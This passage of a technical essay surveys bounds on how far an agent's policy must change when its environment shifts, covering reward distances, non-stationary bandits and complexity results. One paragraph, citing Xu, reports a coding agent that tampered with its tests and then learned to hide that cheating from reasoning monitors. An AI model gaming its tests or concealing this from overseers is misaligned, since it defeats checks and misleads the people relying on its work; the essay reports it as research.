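Let $\theta_P$ and $\theta_Q$ be the best parameters for the old and new data, and let $g_P(\theta)$ and $g_Q(\theta)$ be the average gradients.

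1. The slope is zero at the bottom of a bowl, so $g_P(\theta_P)=0$ and $g_Q(\theta_Q)=0$.
2. By strong convexity, $\gamma\|\theta_P-\theta_Q\|\le\|g_Q(\theta_P)-g_Q(\theta_Q)\|=\|g_Q(\theta_P)\|$.
3. Since $g_P(\theta_P)=0$, the right-hand side equals $\|g_Q(\theta_P)-g_P(\theta_P)\|$. These two gradients use the same parameters and differ only in the data. Turning $P$ into $Q$ moves the data by an average distance of $W_1(P,Q)$, so the gradients differ by at most $\beta\,W_1(P,Q)$.

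Dividing by $\gamma$ gives

$$\|\theta_P-\theta_Q\|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,W_1(P,Q).$$

Perdomo and colleagues state this for data that respond to the model, but the proof works for any two distributions.

When the task is to estimate a mean with squared error, $\beta=\gamma$, so the estimate can move by at most the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the car estimates how late other drivers brake, on a scale where the old data follow $N(0,1)$. If the drivers all brake later and the distribution becomes $N(0.798,1)$, the Wasserstein distance is 0.798 and the estimate moves by 0.798, the most the bound allows. If the drivers instead become more varied, the distribution might become $N(0,4)$, with a standard deviation of 2. Moving each point $z$ to $2z$ produces this distribution with the smallest average movement, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the Wasserstein distance is again about 0.798. But the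 mean is still zero, so the estimate does not move.

Extra variety requires more adaptation than later braking if a cautious car instead estimates the 95th percentile, to leave room for all but the 5% of drivers who brake latest. Later braking again raises the estimate by 0.798, from 1.645 to 2.443. Extra variety raises it by 1.645, to 3.290, which is about twice the Wasserstein distance. The usual loss for estimating percentiles has a gradient that jumps when a data point crosses the estimate, so no finite $\beta$ exists and the bound does not apply. Therefore, which of two equally large shifts requires more adaptation depends on what the agent has to learn from the data.

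The bound loses this information in step 3. Step 2 already limits the movement to $\|g_Q(\theta_P)\|/\gamma$, the norm of the gradient on the new data at the old parameters, divided by $\gamma$. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) uses an inequality of this form. For the mean of the more varied drivers, the step 2 limit is correctly zero. But computing the gradient usually requires labels for the new data, and people measure distances partly to avoid collecting them.

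*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the strong convexity assumption need hold only for the average loss. This makes it easier to meet, because a single data point rarely determines every parameter. The constant in the bound can still be large. In a simulation of credit scoring by Perdomo and colleagues, $\gamma$ was about 0.054 and $\beta$ at least 2, so the bound allows the parameters to move more than 36 times as far as the data.

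Without strong convexity, there may be no limit. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss $\beta y\theta$ with $\theta$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The best $\theta$ is $-0.5$ if $y$ is slightly positive and $0.5$ if it is slightly negative, so a tiny change in the data can move the best parameter across its whole range. The loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't cover most of the policies in this field. The theorem also bounds the change in parameters, which can be large even if the action probabilities stay the same.

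### The simulation lemma

For agents, the standard result is the simulation lemma, which compares the return of one policy in two MDPs. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that the highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest L1 distance between the old and new transition probabilities from any state, meaning the sum of the absolute differences. If the rewards stay the same, the lemma limits the change in return to

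$$|V-V'|\le\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and an L1 distance of 0.01, this is 49.5 out of a possible 100, even though only 0.5% of the probability has moved. The L1 distance is twice the probability moved because it includes both the decrease in one place and the increase in another.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the old lemma's bound is too loose and found the exact worst case. The usual proof adds a new error at every step without subtracting the probability that has already been misplaced. If each step adds 0.01, the proof allows the L1 distance between the old and new state distributions to reach 2 after 200 steps and 3 after 300, but the distance can't exceed 2, its value when the distributions don't overlap at all.

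Lobel and Parr instead tracked the overlap, the share of probability on which the two environments agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of it, so after 100 steps at least $0.995^{100}$, or 61%, is left. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$|V-V'|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

| L1 distance | Old lemma | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
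| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

A two-state example reaches the worst case exactly. In the old environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the new one, it has a 0.5% chance per step of falling into a state where it gets no reward from then on. The agent loses a third of its return, although the difference takes 200 steps on average to appear.

The lemma bounds the change in one policy's return, not its regret. In the example with two states, the regret is zero because the agent has no choice of action. To bound the regret of a policy that was best in the old environment, Lobel and Parr double the lemma's bound, because the old policy can do worse than before while another policy does better. The resulting bound on regret is 66.2.

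A loss of about 50 is possible. Suppose a delivery robot picks one of two routes at the start and earns 1 per step until it breaks down, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 0.5% risk of breakdown per step on either route. The risk then rises to 1% on its usual route and falls to zero on the other, and each change has an L1 distance of 0.01. The usual route is now worth about 50 and the other is worth 100. This small shift therefore causes a regret of about 50 if the robot keeps to its usual route, but the robot can recover by changing a single decision.

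L1 distance also ignores how close two states are. If every action now takes the car exactly one centimetre further than before, the old and new next states never coincide. The L1 distance is then 2, its maximum, and the bound allows a change of 99 out of 100. A Wasserstein distance would be one centimetre. For smooth dynamics, Lobel and Parr mention related bounds that account for how close the states are.

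The simulation lemma guarantees that the old policy is still good enough, and the required adaptation is zero, if twice the bound is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. But for a tolerance of 1 in 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, the L1 distance has to be below about 0.0001, which few engineers could verify from data.

### When the best policy flips

In the merging example, the car's policy could flip between going ahead of a lorry, worth 10.00, and going behind it, worth 9.99, for almost no gain. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that something similar can happen in any MDP where two actions tie for best.

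Xu first shows that if no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the optimal value changes by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The old policy's regret is then at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, by the doubling argument. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward change of 0.00001, this limit is 0.002 out of 100.

No such limit applies to the policy. The proof takes a state with two equally good actions and raises the value of one by a tiny amount. It then uses the Bellman equation to find rewards that would produce the new values. In this equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. The new rewards differ from the old ones by less than twice that amount, but a policy that always took the other action must now switch entirely to the raised one to be optimal. If the old policy divided its choices equally among $m$ tied actions, the total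 variation distance between the old and new action probabilities is $(m-1)/m$, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten, however small the change in reward.

If the best action's value is clearly higher than every other action's, small reward changes won't change which action is best. When each reward changes by at most $\delta$, each action's value changes by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so an action that leads by $\Delta$ stays the best if $\delta$ is smaller than $\Delta(1-\gamma)/2$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a lead of 1, every reward could change by just under 0.005 without changing the best action. To predict whether a small shift will change the best policy, an engineer therefore needs to know the lead as well as the size of the shift. Many agents already estimate the values of their actions, so they can estimate the lead too, though only as accurately as those values.

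Ties are common in language models trained by reinforcement learning, because many answers can earn the same reward. Xu points out that a slight penalty for length can then switch a model from long answers to short ones. Xu also discusses a coding agent that learned to cheat by tampering with the tests it had to pass. When its trainers began to penalise written reasoning that revealed cheating, the agent learned to cheat without revealing it. Xu interprets this as a policy flip, but nobody knows how large the change in reward was, so the example is weak evidence that a small change was enough.

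### Smoothing the policy with entropy

One way to prevent flips is to reward the agent for acting unpredictably. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus at each step of $\alpha$ times the entropy of the action probabilities, where entropy is a measure of how evenly they are spread. The constant $\alpha$ is called the temperature. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}},$$

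where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, including future bonuses. Actions with nearly equal values get nearly equal probabilities. At a temperature of 0.1, the car merges ahead of the lorry 52.5% of the time, and when the two values swap, it does so 47.5% of the time. The policy moves by 0.05 in total variation instead of 1.

Xu proves that, in general, changing the rewards by at most $\delta$ moves this policy by at most

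$$\frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

in total variation. The formula combines the limit on how far values move with the fact that a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the values.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes takes worse actions by design. Over an infinite future, the bonus can total up to $\alpha\ln k/(1-\gamma)$ for $k$ actions, so the agent may give up that much reward to obtain it. With three actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a temperature of 0.1, this is 11 out of 100. With the same settings, a reward change of 0.001 can move the policy by at most 0.5 in total variation. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 reduces the maximum loss to 1.1 but raises the limit on movement to 5, which rules nothing out because total variation cannot exceed 1.

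Fine-tuning of language models often uses a related penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. Like an entropy bonus, it breaks ties between policies with equal reward, but it favours the policy closest to the original. Training with this penalty therefore comes closer to finding the required adaptation, whereas an entropy bonus may move a policy that was already good enough.

### Reward changes that leave the best policy alone

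Large changes in reward can also have no effect on the best policy. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, replaces the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is 0 on the slip road and 100 on the motorway, and the discount factor is 0.99. The car gets an extra 99 when it merges and loses 1 at every later step on the motorway. After discounting, those losses add up to exactly 99, so the total effect is zero. In general, the added rewards cancel from one step to the next and leave $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the car starts. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best.

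Choosing a larger $\Phi$ can make this shift arbitrarily large. Conversely, two reward functions can be almost identical numerically and reward opposite behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of multiplying any non-constant reward by a tiny positive number and by its negative. It also cites a theorem showing that all the changes that preserve the ordering of policies from best to worst in a given environment are potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and redistributing a reward among the possible next states without changing its average. For example, an action that always gives a reward of 1 may instead give 2 half the time and 0 otherwise.

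A useful distance between rewards should therefore ignore such changes. The method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), called EPIC, first replaces each reward by

$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn at random. If one adds a potential to $R$, all the terms containing it cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. It does not need the transition probabilities. The paper proves that the distance bounds the regret of a policy that is optimal for one reward when the other applies. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in new environments.

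Skalse and colleagues object that this bound covers only optimal policies, which real training rarely finds, and that it measures regret in an unhelpful way. Under their own definition of worst-case regret, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, which use the transition probabilities. One version picks a reference policy with value function $V$ and replaces each reward by the average over next states of

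$$R(s,a,S')-V(s)+\gamma V(S').$$

STARC then divides the result by its overall size and measures the remaining difference. STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, for all pairs of policies. If two rewards are close, a policy that improves on another under one reward cannot be much worse under the other. If they are far apart, the rewards seriously conflict over some pair of policies. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. In experiments by Skalse and colleagues, STARC distances could also track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC.

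STARC ignores scale, so a trivial conflict can produce as large a distance as a serious one. Suppose the car has only two actions, with rewards of 10.00 and 9.99. Subtracting the average leaves 0.005 and −0.005, and dividing by the overall size leaves about 0.71 and −0.71. If the rewards swap, the signs reverse, and the distance is as large as it can be. This is right in relative terms, since the old policy has gone from the best possible to the worst possible, but the policy loses only 0.01 per decision. An engineer with an absolute tolerance has to restore the scale before deciding whether the policy needs to change.

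### The least change that makes success certain

The distance a policy must move can be calculated exactly for tasks with one step and a reward of 1 or 0, such as a language model answering a question correctly or not. Let $p$ be the probability that the old policy $\pi_0$ succeeds under the new conditions. A lemma in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) identifies the policy closest to $\pi_0$ that always succeeds, and the lemma's proof gives the distance between the two.

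Let $S$ be the set of successful answers. A policy $q$ that always succeeds gives probability only to answers in $S$. For these answers, the old probability $\pi_0(y)$ equals $p$ times $\pi_0(y\mid S)$, the probability of $y$ given that the old policy succeeded. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\ln p.$$

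Only the first term on the right depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q=\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$. The closest successful policy is therefore the old one with its failures removed and the probabilities of its successes scaled up to sum to 1. Its distance from the old policy is $-\ln p$.

For example, suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 to two correct answers and 0.5 to wrong ones. The closest policy that always succeeds gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, at a KL divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A policy that always gave the second correct answer would succeed just as often, but its divergence would be 1.61.

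The same reasoning works if success does not have to be certain. To raise the success rate from $p$ to $r$, the least change is

$$r\ln\frac{r}{p}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}.$$

| Old success rate | Least KL for certain success | Least KL for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.76 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 3.82 |

The size of the shift affects these figures only through the old policy's success rate. If the old policy's answers are still correct, it doesn't need to change, even if every question looks different. Changing a single word can require a KL divergence of 4.6 if it reduces the success rate to 1%.

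Performance determines how far the policy must move here because the reward is either 1 or 0. In general it is a poor guide, because two rewards can be nearly tied, like 10.00 and 9.99, or one outcome can be so bad that a single rare failure dominates the average. The result applies to each situation separately, so an overall success rate gives only a minimum for the average change needed, and the true figure may be much higher. If a model succeeds half the time on every question, the average change needed is 0.69. If it succeeds 99% of the time on half of the questions and 1% on the others, its overall success rate is still 50%, but the average change needed is 2.3.

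These figures average over the new policy's answers. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the old policy's answers, is infinite unless the old policy always succeeded. Shenfeld and colleagues use this second direction to relate policy change to forgetting.

For tasks with many steps, $-\ln p$ is still a lower bound on the KL divergence summed over a whole attempt, provided some policy can always succeed. The pick-and-place robot's success rate fell to about 10% when somebody changed the table's height, so it would need a total KL divergence of at least 2.3 to succeed every time. With a person standing nearby, its success rate was still about 65%, so the minimum is 0.43. The closest successful policy may be further away than the minimum, because reaching the minimum would mean removing all the failures from the robot's record, including those in which an object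 happened to slip, and the robot can change only its own actions.

Training may also move a policy further than necessary. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to reward, converge to the closest successful policy that the model can represent. However, the proof assumes that the set of possible policies has a simple geometric structure, which is generally not true for neural networks. Supervised fine-tuning has no such tendency, because it trains the model to copy whatever correct answers its trainers supply. In the example with two correct answers, a trainer who always supplied the second one would cause a change of 1.61 when 0.69 was enough.

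## What can be proved about the speed and cost of adapting

An engineer who knows how far a policy must move still has to decide how fast to move it. The merging car will be driving for traffic that has already changed if it adapts too slowly, and will react to noise if it adapts too quickly. Some theorems address the best speed and the reward an agent must lose while it catches up. Another theorem addresses the computing time needed to update an agent's values, but since October 2026 its main assumption can no longer be relied on.

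### Tracking a drifting quantity

Suppose the car keeps an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the average gap that other drivers leave. The true average follows a random walk, moving at each step by a random amount with mean zero and variance $q$. The car observes it with noise of variance $r$, and after each observation $y$ it updates the estimate:

$$\hat{x}\leftarrow\hat{x}+K(y-\hat{x}).$$

The gain $K$ is the share of each surprise that the car treats as real. The Kalman filter sets $K$ to minimise the expected squared error, and $K$ settles at a constant value after many steps.

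1. Let $P$ be the variance of the error just before an observation. The update keeps a share $1-K$ of the old error and adds a share $K$ of the noise, so the variance becomes $(1-K)^2P+K^2r$.
2. This is smallest when $K=P/(P+r)$, and it then equals $Kr$.
3. Before the next observation, drift adds $q$. In the steady state this brings the variance back to $P$, so $P=Kr+q$.
4. Rearranging the formula for $K$ in step 2 gives $P=Kr/(1-K)$. Setting the two expressions for $P$ equal gives $K^2/(1-K)=q/r$.

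With $\lambda=q/r$, the solution is

$$K=\frac{-\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+4\lambda}}{2}.$$

| Drift variance / noise variance | Gain | Observations to absorb 90% of a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 231 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 24 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1 |

When the ratio rises from 0.01 to 1, the share of each surprise that the car should correct for becomes about 6.5 times as large. The surprises also grow, so the estimate typically moves ten times as far per step, as does the true average. For slow drift, this share, called the gain, is roughly the square root of the ratio.

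The best gain depends only on the ratio of the drift variance to the sensor noise variance. If heavy rain made both variances a hundred times as large, the best gain would stay the same. Measuring the drift alone is therefore not enough to determine how fast to adapt.

Setting the gain too low or too high can greatly increase the variance of the car's error. If the ratio is 1 and the car uses the gain suited to a ratio of 0.01, the variance is 7.4 times the minimum. If the ratio is 0.01 and the car uses the gain suited to a ratio of 1, the variance is 4.7 times the minimum.

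The same update is a step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12(y-\hat{x})^2$, with $K$ as the learning rate. If nothing drifts, the best learning rate shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but with steady drift it has to stay above zero. *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift* (Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues, 2023) extends this to models with many parameters. It derives the best schedule for linear regression and shows that the learning rate should typically increase when the distribution shifts. For other convex losses, its upper and lower bounds on the excess loss differ only by constant factors. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, its schedule only minimises an upper bound, so the result is less informative about most policies.

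### Regret when the best action changes

The car observes other drivers' gaps whatever it does, but an agent usually sees only the reward of the action it took. To find out whether another action has improved, the agent has to try it and risk a lower reward. The simplest model of this is the bandit problem, which has a set of actions with unknown average rewards and no states.

Let $\mu_t(a)$ be the average reward of action $a$ at step $t$, between 0 and 1. Dynamic regret compares the agent's choices $a_t$ with the best action at each step:

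$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a\mu_t(a)-\mu_t(a_t)\Big).$$

The more common kind of regret compares the agent with the best single action for the whole period. If two lanes alternate as the faster one, a driver who never changes lanes may have no regret of this kind despite spending half the journey in the slower lane.

A variation budget is a limit $V$ on how much the average rewards change in total:

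$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a|\mu_{t+1}(a)-\mu_t(a)|\le V.$$

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) proved in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that, for a fixed number of actions, the best achievable worst-case dynamic regret grows as $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Their method discards its past data and restarts every $w$ steps.

- Finding the best single action for a block of $w$ steps costs about $\sqrt{w}$ in lost reward. There are $T/w$ blocks, so the total learning cost is $T/\sqrt{w}$.
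- The best single action for a block may be worse than the best action at a given step, by an amount proportional to the change within the block. Over all blocks, this costs at most about $Vw$.

Longer blocks reduce the first loss and increase the second. The two are equal when $w=(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives the stated rate.

To show that no method can do much better, one can construct an environment where, in each block, one action is better by $1/\sqrt{w}$ and the agent isn't told which. This advantage is too small to detect reliably in $w$ steps, so the agent keeps losing about $1/\sqrt{w}$ per step. Changing the better action in every block gives a total variation of about $(T/w)/\sqrt{w}$. With the same block length as before, this variation equals $V$ and the agent's total loss is again $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

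The worst-case loss per step is the cube root of $V/T$, so it doubles when the environment changes eight times as fast. The actual loss may be much lower. If the rewards of all actions rise and fall together, $V$ can be large while the best action stays the same. How the change is spread over time also matters. A million steps with one jump of size 1 have the same $V$ as a million steps of slow drift adding up to 1, but with a single jump an agent can limit its regret to around $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000, compared with 10,000 under the general rate.

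An MDP needs a budget for transitions as well as one for rewards. Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, define them as

$$B_p=\sum_k\sup_{s,a}\|P_{k+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_k(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1,\qquad B_r=\sum_k\sup_{s,a}|R_{k+1}(s,a)-R_k(s,a)|,$$

where $k$ numbers the agent's successive episodes. Each term counts only the largest change at any state-action pair. A change in how drivers behave at one rarely used junction can therefore use as much of the budget as the same change everywhere.

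The known rates for MDPs have the same powers of the budget and of time. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, quote a bound by Mao and colleagues of

$$S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}H\,T^{2/3},$$

up to logarithmic factors, for $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a total variation of $\Delta$. With eight times as many states, the bound doubles even if the measured shift stays the same.

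### When nobody knows the budget

The best block length depends on how much the environment will change, which an engineer can rarely know in advance. The table shows what happens in a bandit problem with a million steps if the engineer assumes the wrong budget, again ignoring constant factors.

| True budget | Assumed budget | Block length | Learning cost | Cost of change within blocks | Total |
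|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 2,500 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 8 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 8 | 2,500 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 22,500 |

Assuming too little change more than doubles the loss here, while assuming too much raises it by only an eighth. When in doubt, it therefore seems better to restart too often than too rarely, at least if the worst case is the main concern.

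*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents a method that does not need to know the amount of change $V$ in advance. The method runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over periods of many different lengths and restarts when it detects from their results that the environment has changed. Its regret is of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, in bandit problems and in several kinds of MDP. If the environment changes in a few jumps, the regret is lower, about $\sqrt{LT}$, where $L$ is the number of stretches without change. An agent can therefore match the best worst-case rate without anyone measuring the shift in advance, although it still loses reward before it detects a change.

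These bounds count steps of interaction and treat computation as free. On a real machine, the environment continues to change while the agent computes. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box, where each policy update takes one second. If it observes the box every second, it can predict the box's position well but has time for only one update between observations. If it observes the box every three seconds, it has time for three updates, and its policy is nearly optimal for a position that it predicts less accurately. (They choose the interval by forecasting the environment.)

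### How long it takes to update the values

Papadimitriou and Peng studied the computing time needed to adapt separately from learning from data. In their setting, the algorithm knows the whole MDP and has already solved it. Then the environment changes in the smallest possible way. For a single state-action pair, some probability moves from one next state to another, and the algorithm is told exactly what changed.

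Writing out the new best policy could take a very long time, because a change in the value of one state can change the best action in almost every other state. The proof therefore covers only the task of approximating the best policy's return from the starting state. It shows that if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true, even this takes about $(SAH)^{1-o(1)}$ time per change, averaged over a long sequence of changes, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as the MDP grows. If each action leads to only a few possible next states, solving the MDP from scratch takes roughly $SAH$ operations, so updating would be barely faster than starting again.

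The hypothesis, SETH for short, is about $k$-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses such as "$x$ or not $y$", each with at most $k$ literals. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. According to SETH, for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a clause length $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in only $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps.

The proof shows that fast updates would make $k$-SAT too easy, and it has three main steps.

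The first step turns a formula with $n$ variables into two lists of vectors. It divides the variables into two halves and lists all $N=2^{n/2}$ settings of each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting satisfies that clause and 1 if it doesn't. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example with the clauses "$x_1$ or $y_1$", "not $x_1$ or $y_2$" and "$x_2$ or not $y_1$". Setting $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true gives $(1,0,0)$, and setting $y_1$ true and $y_2$ false gives $(0,1,1)$. These vectors are orthogonal, meaning they have no 1 in the same place, so together the two settings satisfy every clause. An algorithm that finds an orthogonal pair in time $N^{1.9}$ would solve the formula in about $2^{0.95n}$ steps, which SETH rules out for long enough clauses.

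The second step is a theorem from *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams, 2017). It concerns two lists of $N$ sets where either some set $C$ in the second list lies entirely inside a set $B$ in the first, or every overlap between a $B$ and a $C$ is a tiny fraction of $C$. If SETH is true, telling these two cases apart takes almost $N^2$ steps, so an algorithm can't save much time by settling for a rough answer.

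In the third step, Papadimitriou and Peng turn these sets into an MDP. In essence, the agent chooses a set $B$ from the first list and lands on a random element of it. The element leads to a reward if it belongs to the current set $C$ from the second list. Otherwise, the agent can try again, for about $b/c$ attempts in total, where $b$ and $c$ are the sizes of the sets. If $C$ lies inside $B$, each attempt succeeds with probability $c/b$, so the agent succeeds at least 63% of the time. If all overlaps are tiny, the agent almost always fails, and the best return is at most $H/100$, compared with at least $H/4$ when $C$ lies inside $B$.

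Changing a few transitions replaces $C$ with the next set in the second list. The sets are small, so going through the whole list takes only slightly more than $N$ changes. If the algorithm could update the best return in time $N^{0.9}$ after each change, it would compare the two lists in time about $N^{1.9}$, which contradicts the second step.

Adding a new action to a state is much easier. Papadimitriou and Peng show that the time needed per addition is polynomial in the horizon and in $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, and does not grow with the number of states. A new action can only raise a state's value, so the value can change noticeably only a limited number of times, whereas in the hard sequence values can go up and down indefinitely. So if drivers start to respond to indicator lights, a car that has never used them may be easier to update than one whose existing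 manoeuvres now have different outcomes.

### The loss of the assumption

OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, their blog, reported that week. This hypothesis is weaker than SETH, so SETH is false too. Anthropic announced its own refutation on the same day, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. For every fixed clause length, the new algorithms take

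$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. For large $n$, this is far below $2^{0.95n}$. Ryan Williams, who co-wrote the 2017 theorem about overlapping sets, had long been a public sceptic of the exponential time hypothesis and felt vindicated, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

The lower bound on updating an MDP is therefore no longer supported. Its proof shows that fast updates would give a fast algorithm for $k$-SAT, which is no longer a contradiction. This does not provide a fast update method, because the proof doesn't show that a fast algorithm for $k$-SAT would give fast updates. The method for adding actions never depended on SETH.

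Papadimitriou and Peng also suggested that restarting may be better than updating, but their computational argument for this is now much weaker. The bandit methods instead restart because old data become misleading, and their regret bounds don't depend on SETH.

The most promising repair is to assume directly that finding orthogonal vectors is hard. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no algorithm beats $N^2$ by a fixed power of $N$ when the vectors' length is a large enough multiple of $\log N$. *On The Hardness of Approximate and Exact (Bichromatic) Maximum Inner Product* (Chen, 2018) shows that this conjecture implies that the largest overlap between a set from one list and a set from another is hard to approximate. The MDP theorem probably holds under the same assumption, since its proof uses SETH only to obtain a result of this kind. Details such as the requirement that all sets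 in a list have equal size would still need checking, and no published version of the theorem seems to include that check.

Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that refuting SETH did not refute the conjecture. Nobody knows how to use the new algorithms to find orthogonal vectors faster, and the best known method for vectors of length $c\log N$ takes time $N^{2-1/O(\log c)}$, so its advantage over exhaustive search disappears as $c$ grows. But SETH implied the conjecture and was one of the main reasons to believe it. Chukhin proves a version for somewhat longer vectors and for circuits of any fixed depth, in which signals pass through only a limited number of gates. General algorithms don't have this restriction, so the result is only modest evidence for the conjecture.

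Other proposed replacements for SETH do not repair the theorem as directly. Brunner and colleagues use a 1990 hypothesis equivalent to 3-SAT having no algorithm that takes $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. It preserves many lower bounds for problems that take exponential time, with a small loss in the exponent. But fast MDP updates would imply only roughly a $2^{0.95n}$ algorithm for $k$-SAT, which would not contradict the hypothesis. Zhou shows that orthogonal vectors are hard to find under a newer hypothesis about a special family of formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows. That result covers vectors whose length grows faster than $(\log N)^2$, but the known proofs for approximate overlaps start from vectors whose length is proportional to $\log N$.

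## Setting the threshold at which a shift calls for action

Wei and Luo's method needs a threshold to detect that the environment has changed, at which point it restarts the agent's learning. Any system that retrains a model, alerts an operator or makes a car more cautious when a measured shift gets too large also needs one. A threshold may be meant to show that something has changed, that the change does harm, or that the agent will not recover by itself. Inputs alone can reveal a change, but detecting harm requires losses, rewards or something that reliably predicts them. Judging whether an agent will recover requires knowing how it coped with earlier shifts, and Tomashevskiy bases the recovery threshold for the merging car on this. In practice, people often choose a threshold that detects change and then treat it as a threshold for harm.

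### Statistical significance

Suppose an engineer measures the gaps between cars 100,000 times in the old traffic and 100,000 times in the new, and the mean has moved by 0.02 standard deviations. For $n$ samples on each side and a shift of $d$ standard deviations, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{d}{\sqrt{1/n+1/n}}=d\sqrt{n/2},$$

which is 4.5 here. Chance alone would produce a value this far from zero less than once in 100,000 tries, so the traffic has almost certainly changed. But if the gaps have a standard deviation of half a second, the mean has moved by a hundredth of a second, and the car can probably ignore it.

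With 20 samples on each side, a shift of half a standard deviation gives an average $z$ of only 1.6. The usual 5% threshold is 1.96, so the test would miss this shift more often than not. Significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the shift, so a large enough sample makes any shift significant, even one 25 times smaller.

In a large sample, even a small shift can be statistically significant. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (Du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from credit scoring, in which a bank's clients go from 50% men to 50.5%. With 100,000 clients, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so chance would rarely produce such a difference. Yet the effect size, the change divided by the standard deviation, is only 0.01. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population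 stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared US cancer patients from different years. Most of the differences were statistically significant, but their effect sizes were between 0.01 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The population stability index

Banks have an established rule for deciding when a shift is large enough to matter. A bank that lends money with the help of a scoring model may have to wait a year to see who defaults, so in the meantime it checks whether its applicants still resemble those it built the model on. It sorts them into bins, for example by credit score, and computes the population stability index:

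$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_{j}(p_j-q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

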